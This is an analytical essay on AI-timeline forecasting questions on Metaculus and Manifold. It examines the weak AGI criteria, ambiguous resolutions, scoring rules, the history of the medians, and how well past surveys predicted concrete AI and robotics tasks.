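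Some people doubt that even these conditions are enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that they are too weak at 76%, on the grounds that a rigid model that could not create new capabilities for itself might still satisfy them. The market had only seven traders and its creator will settle it by personal judgement, so the percentage means little. But the worry is reasonable, because the four tests are fixed and a company could prepare one large model for all four.

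### Whether anyone will try

Defenders of the weak AGI question can point out that no specialized system has satisfied it so far. RoBERTa, UNICORN, Go-Explore and OpenAI's explorer program each did something that had once looked like a sign of intelligence, but none came close to meeting the other conditions. A question about any single condition might have been resolved years ago by a system that nobody would call general.

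Critics reply that the date now depends on whether someone bothers with a video game from 1984. In the GPT-4 era, one commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* wrote that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that some system will be able to meet all four conditions by the end of 2027 but, if one can, sees only an even chance that anyone will demonstrate or credibly claim it by then. The right forecast is 45%, which a reader would mistake for serious doubt about AI.

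If a hobbyist can get a model through *Portal* for less than 600 dollars, money is not the obstacle. The Turing test would be harder to organise, since someone has to find informed judges and human volunteers and run enough rounds to show reliability. The rules accept a credible statement from the developers in place of either test, but a developer that wants attention has better things to announce. Back-dating the answer would not help much either, because it requires an earlier public description of the model's performance, and there won't be one if the model has never played the game.

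Developers train their models for the tests that customers and journalists watch, and hardly any of them would train a general-purpose model for *Montezuma's Revenge*. If such a model learned the game anyway, its success would be better evidence of general ability than a high score on a famous benchmark. However, this neglect also makes the date of that success less meaningful.

In the 2016 survey that its Atari milestone comes from, AI Impacts addressed the problem of neglect by telling respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. Respondents therefore judged ability directly, but this definition suits a survey better than a forecasting platform, whose administrators would have to rule on a program that nobody had built. Marcus and Brundage accepted this difficulty in their bet.

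Another remedy is to allow one miss, much as Marcus asked Musk for three tasks out of five. With the probabilities in the earlier example, the chance of meeting at least three of the four conditions is 97%, compared with 56% for all four, so one neglected test could no longer delay the answer by itself. But the condition most likely to be missed is the game, and the other three are the written tests that language models learned together. A system that could talk, resolve pronouns and do school mathematics would count as weakly general without having had to act.

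## What the platforms' probabilities measure

Metaculus and Manifold don't require people to read a question's terms before they forecast. Someone who has seen only the words "weakly general AI" can enter a date. The community prediction gives that date the same weight as an equally recent one from someone who has looked up the rules of the Loebner Prize. The published median could therefore be a forecast of the four conditions, of whatever people take "general AI" to mean, or of a blend of the two.

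People who quote the forecasts often leave out the conditions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a table of "AGI timelines" that lists the Metaculus community's forecast, 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, alongside those of Elon Musk and the head of DeepMind. The Metaculus figures match question 5121, the harder of the two AGI questions. The note beside them gives the month and the number of forecasters but not the conditions, one of which is that a robot assembles a model Ferrari.

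### Whether forecasters read the terms

The usual defence is that regular forecasters earn points by noticing where the criteria differ from the question's title. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes Metaculus users who put immense effort into every part of the process, "especially rules-lawyering the resolution criteria". He quotes one of the site's top 100 forecasters, who worried less about whether an AI could pass all the weak AGI tests within a decade than about whether any AI actually would, a concern that only someone who had read the terms would have.

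Such people may be a minority. In October 2026, the weak AGI question had about 1,800 forecasters and 682 comments. Even if each comment came from a different forecaster, more than 60% of the forecasters had never commented, though they may still have read the terms.

In January 2025 forecasters were 99% sure that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it before 2030. But on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus, the sceptic, an 83% chance of winning. The two forecasts are compatible because the bet ends two years earlier and Brundage needs eight tasks out of ten to win.

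In the October 2026 listing, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from their weak AGI date of September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI, 8 November 2030. The questions' terms may explain this order, because a superintelligence could exist for a while before anyone had it build a model car, as the general AI question requires. The order makes little sense from the titles alone, since a superintelligent machine ought to be a general one. The forecasts had the same order in February 2025. The comparison is rough, because it adds one median to another and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Some of the 357 may also have pictured something much more capable than a system that passes the weak AGI tests.

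The robot question with stricter terms has the lower forecast. In December 2025, the probability on Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* was 49% for a robot before 2030, about twice the 24% that the mirror of the cook question had shown in September. The cook question's 1% limit on failures could explain the gap, but so could chance, because the cook market had only 12 traders.

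### How related questions ended

The terms of a forecasting question may not fit what happens, even if the forecaster knows them well. In December 2016, five months after the first Winograd contest, Metaculus users began forecasting whether the next one would bring significant progress. That question, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Metaculus, 2016), ended with a community prediction of 33% and resolved as ambiguous in June 2018. Three days later, Anthony (2018) asked about the following contest in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*. The median prediction was 88.7, and administrators resolved that question as ambiguous too, on December 31, 2020.

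The likely reason is that there was nothing to score, since the contest took place only once, in 2016, according to the history by Kocijan and colleagues. Nobody earned points, but the second group's forecasts were close to the state of the art. RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the published schemas in November 2019. The forecasts are less impressive than they look, because the group could keep changing them until May 2020.

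A third question resolved cleanly, and the community got it wrong. SuperGLUE is a collection of language tests that includes Winograd schemas. Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) closed with an 85% chance that a model would average at least 90% on it by then, and none did. The community's baseline score was −125.7. Metaculus calculates this score for a yes-or-no question as

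100 × log₂(p / 0.5)

where p is the probability given to what actually happened, and averages it over the time the question was open. Someone who stays at 50% gets zero. A score of −125.7 is what a forecaster would get by staying at about 79% for the wrong answer.

One miss is weak evidence of a general tendency to overestimate AI, since events with an 85% chance don't happen about one time in seven. The ambiguous results are more informative. Three of these four questions, including the one about the Loebner silver medal, ended without a score because their criteria depended on someone else holding a contest.

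An ambiguous resolution doesn't affect forecasters' scores, so they have no reason to allow for one. The 26% on the cook question is therefore best understood as the chance of a "yes" if administrators reach a verdict. Suppose a forecaster expects a clear "yes" with 20% probability, a clear "no" with 60%, and an ambiguous resolution with 20%. The forecast with the best expected score is 25%, the 20% chance of a "yes" divided by the 80% chance of a verdict.

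### One novel, three sets of judges

The novel-reading question, another of the five that Barnett wrote from Marcus's letter, has the opposite problem. Hardly any forecasters doubt the answer, but the question stays open. On Metaculus, *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* had a community prediction of 99% from 397 forecasters in October 2024. Two months later, the middle half of forecasts ran from 99% to 99.9%. In November 2025 it was still open, at 99.8%, and there is no sign that it has resolved since.

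On Manifold, the creator of the market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* will judge the same task personally, by giving a model the full text of a novel published after its training and asking questions about it. The market price was 96% in 2025. One trader had argued for a lower price because ChatGPT could not explain a riddle in which patients behind a hospital fence chant "10", poke a curious passer-by in the eye, and then chant "11". ChatGPT treated the numbers as arbitrary. Another user later posted an answer from DeepSeek R1 that correctly explained that the patients were counting their victims.

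Marcus, who set the task, does not think anyone has done it. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying, after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, one of which is the novel task. He and Brundage will both have to accept the judges, who can set a harder test than the creator of the Manifold market has in mind. People who expect a lenient judge can forecast 99.8% without contradicting him.

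In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system has to do three of the five tasks in his letter. Forecasters seem to have predicted something looser, in which different systems could do different tasks. In late 2024 they gave 99% to the film, 99% to the novel, 90% to the proofs, 88% to the code and 26% to the cooking. If the five were independent and any system could do any task, the chance of at least three would be about 99%. The community prediction for more than two was 96%, which makes little allowance for separate programs handling the film, the proofs and the code. A forecaster might reasonably answer that one large model will do all three anyway. That argument was stronger in 2024 than when Marcus wrote the letter, but the five separate questions do not cover whether one system can do all three.

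### Dating the forecasts

Tracking how a forecast has changed requires reliable dates, and the date on a saved copy of a web page can be wrong. One copy of Anthony's weak AGI question is labelled September 2025, but its forecast must be at least seven months older. The copy shows 1,516 forecasters, while the question already had 1,523 in February 2025, and that number normally only rises. The copy's median is 12 November 2027, compared with 19 April 2027 in a copy from the end of August 2025. Anyone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that forecasters had postponed weak AGI by seven months within a few weeks.

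With that copy left out, the readings run as follows. The last column is the date for the harder question, 5121.

| Date of copy | Weak AGI, median | Middle half | Months until the median | First general AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 32 | July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 21 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 | – |
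| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 10 | November 2030 |

Comment counts support the order of the last three rows, rising from 565 to 617 to 682. Longterm Wiki also has a copy of question 5121 from 15 March 2026, with a median of September 2032. Its 650 comments place it correctly, just before the June 2026 reading, which has 654. The medians before and after it both fall in 2033, but the middle half of the June forecast spans twelve years, so a difference of a few months in the median means very little.

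The cook question has far fewer recorded probabilities. The probability was 27% on 20 October 2024 and 26% on 21 December. The only later figures come from the mirror market, where traders put it at 28% in May 2025 and 24% in September. No dated figure from 2026 seems to have survived, so the public record doesn't show how forecasters reacted to that year's progress in robotics.

An unchanged percentage could reflect growing optimism, because the deadline gets closer. Suppose a forecaster at 26% in December 2024 thought the chance of success was the same in each of the five remaining years, about 5.8%. By December 2026, with three years left and no relevant news, the forecast should have fallen to about 17% (1 − 0.74^(3/5)), so a forecaster still at 26% would have become more optimistic. The drop should be smaller for someone who had always expected any success to come late in the decade.

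Forecasts on related questions have moved in opposite directions. On Manifold, the probability for the household robot fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% that December. Meanwhile, the probability that a cheap general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video would be on sale before 2030 rose. It was 45% in October 2025, according to a link beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), and 74% by July 2026 on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. Selling a robot for less than $20,000 is a long way from having it cook with a 1% failure rate, so I would not raise the cook forecast much because of that increase.

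### Why the weak AGI date slipped and came back

Between July 2025 and June 2026 the median for weak AGI moved almost 14 months later, although AI models improved greatly in that time. The simplest explanation is that eleven months had passed without weak AGI. In July 2025 Anthony's forecasters put 25% of their probability before 28 December 2025, 50% before 2 May 2027 and 75% before 9 May 2030. Drawing straight lines between these points gives a rough idea of what the passing of time should have done:

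1. About 34% of the probability lay on dates before 20 June 2026.
2. If weak AGI had not arrived by then, that 34% was gone and 66% remained.
3. The new median is the date by which half of the remainder, 33%, is used up. That is the 67% point of the old forecast, or about May 2029.

The real distribution probably had more weight near the start of the last interval, so the passage of time alone would have moved the median to late 2028 or early 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028, which was later than before but by less than this estimate. On this reading, forecasters did treat the better models as evidence for an earlier date.

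The calculation assumes that forecasters treated the past dates as ruled out, but they may not have, because administrators can backdate the answer to a system's first public description. Forecasters may also have begun to doubt that anyone would run the neglected tests. Newcomers are a less likely cause, since the number of forecasters hardly grew between August and June, though a small group of active users can shift a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Dropping the limit on SAT exams should have made the date earlier.

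By late October, Metaculus' median date for weak AGI was more than nine months earlier than in its June listing, and its median date for general AI was more than two years earlier. The release of GPT-6 Astra in between is the obvious explanation, though the medians alone cannot confirm it. A quarter of the probability for weak AGI now lay before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this probably comes from people who have not updated their forecasts, but someone who thinks Astra already meets the conditions could also defend giving probability to a past date.

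Earlier swings were much larger. According to Alexander, the weak AGI question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again around April 2022, when Google published its language model PaLM. Several forecasters said PaLM had removed a doubt by confirming that larger models keep improving. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised the public far more but barely moved the question. Alexander also noticed that the two AGI questions had moved roughly together, and inferred that the movements reflected views about AI in general rather than the particular tasks. The large shift in autumn 2026 fits this pattern, but the smaller ones of the previous year do not.

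### Waiting years for a score

The weak AGI question opened in January 2020 and will close in 2200 unless it resolves sooner. People who forecast on its first day have gone almost seven years without learning whether they were right, so they have had no chance to correct a bad method. They also have little reason to revisit an old forecast when they can earn points on another question next month.

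Some users seem not to take the exercise seriously. In October 2025, the page let them vote on factors that might shift the date. On Anthony's question, a Chinese war over Taiwan got the most votes, with 27, followed by an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, with 22, while reliable AI agents that could complete more than 50 steps got one.

Manifold's prices can differ from traders' beliefs because a bet ties up mana until the market ends. In September 2025 a "no" share in the cook market cost 0.76 mana. A trader who put the chance of a robot cook at 15% could expect 0.85 back in just over four years, a return of about 2.6% a year. Even someone certain of a "no" would make only 6.6% a year. Most traders could do better with a string of short bets, so they don't correct the price. The same reasoning explains the novel market's price of 96%, where someone certain of the outcome would earn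 about 1% a year. The gap between that price and Metaculus' 99.8% need not reflect any disagreement about novels.

Forecasters also have to predict how administrators will use their discretion. Suppose a forecaster sees a 15% chance that a robot clearly meets the cook standard by 2030, and a further 20% chance of a disputable success, such as one flawless run of twenty dishes without a longer trial. If administrators would accept half of the disputable cases, the right forecast is 25%, of which 10 percentage points depend on the administrators' leniency.

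Forecasts also depend on whether a question asks for a date or a probability. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to have a 50% chance of producing a hit song within ten years, but others who were asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked ten of the survey's tasks and found that asking for a probability led to more pessimistic forecasts for five, more optimistic forecasts for two and no difference for three. The cook question asks for a probability and the weak AGI question asks for a date, which might explain part of the contrast between a pessimistic 26% and an optimistic 2027.

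### How earlier forecasts of tasks turned out

That 2016 survey is also the best test of how well people can forecast concrete AI tasks. AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Rethink Priorities judged that AI had achieved 10 of them by February 2023, when the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. This score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better and a constant 50% scores 0.25. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

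They predicted the total number of tasks well, but not which ones would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as they did. The grading is also somewhat subjective, and Rethink Priorities changed its mind about two tasks after Alexander questioned them.

Nine of the tasks in a 2022 repeat of the survey happened earlier than the new respondents expected, and none happened later, according to Alexander. Some had already happened before the survey, such as an AI beating top poker players, which happened in 2019 but which respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and did five tasks that respondents had thought were four to ten years off. The correlation between the order in which they expected the tasks to happen and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

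Alexander suspects that many respondents were giving a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. Over six years, the expected date for the median task moved three years later. The weak AGI median also moved later, staying 20 to 24 months ahead from July 2025 to June 2026. If the chance of success is the same every month, the median date always stays equally far away, so this pattern is not necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake if the chance is rising and forecasters do not notice.

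Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo in which the Metaculus community beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The margin may be smaller on AI just because those questions were harder. Recent expert forecasts have again underestimated the speed of progress, at least for software. By 8 May, METR's longest 80% horizon had risen by over four-fifths of the amount that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected for the whole of 2026.

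Rethink Priorities found that by 2023 AI had progressed faster in writing and coding than the researchers had expected in 2016, but more slowly in robotics. The researchers had given even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2022. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids that he expected to last for years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company's robots succeeded only about half of the time on such chores. Holson had expected robots to take longer to manage these tasks for the first time. The researchers' mistake was to expect robots to match skilled people too soon, and the cook question, with its 1% limit on failures, is closer to that kind of forecast.
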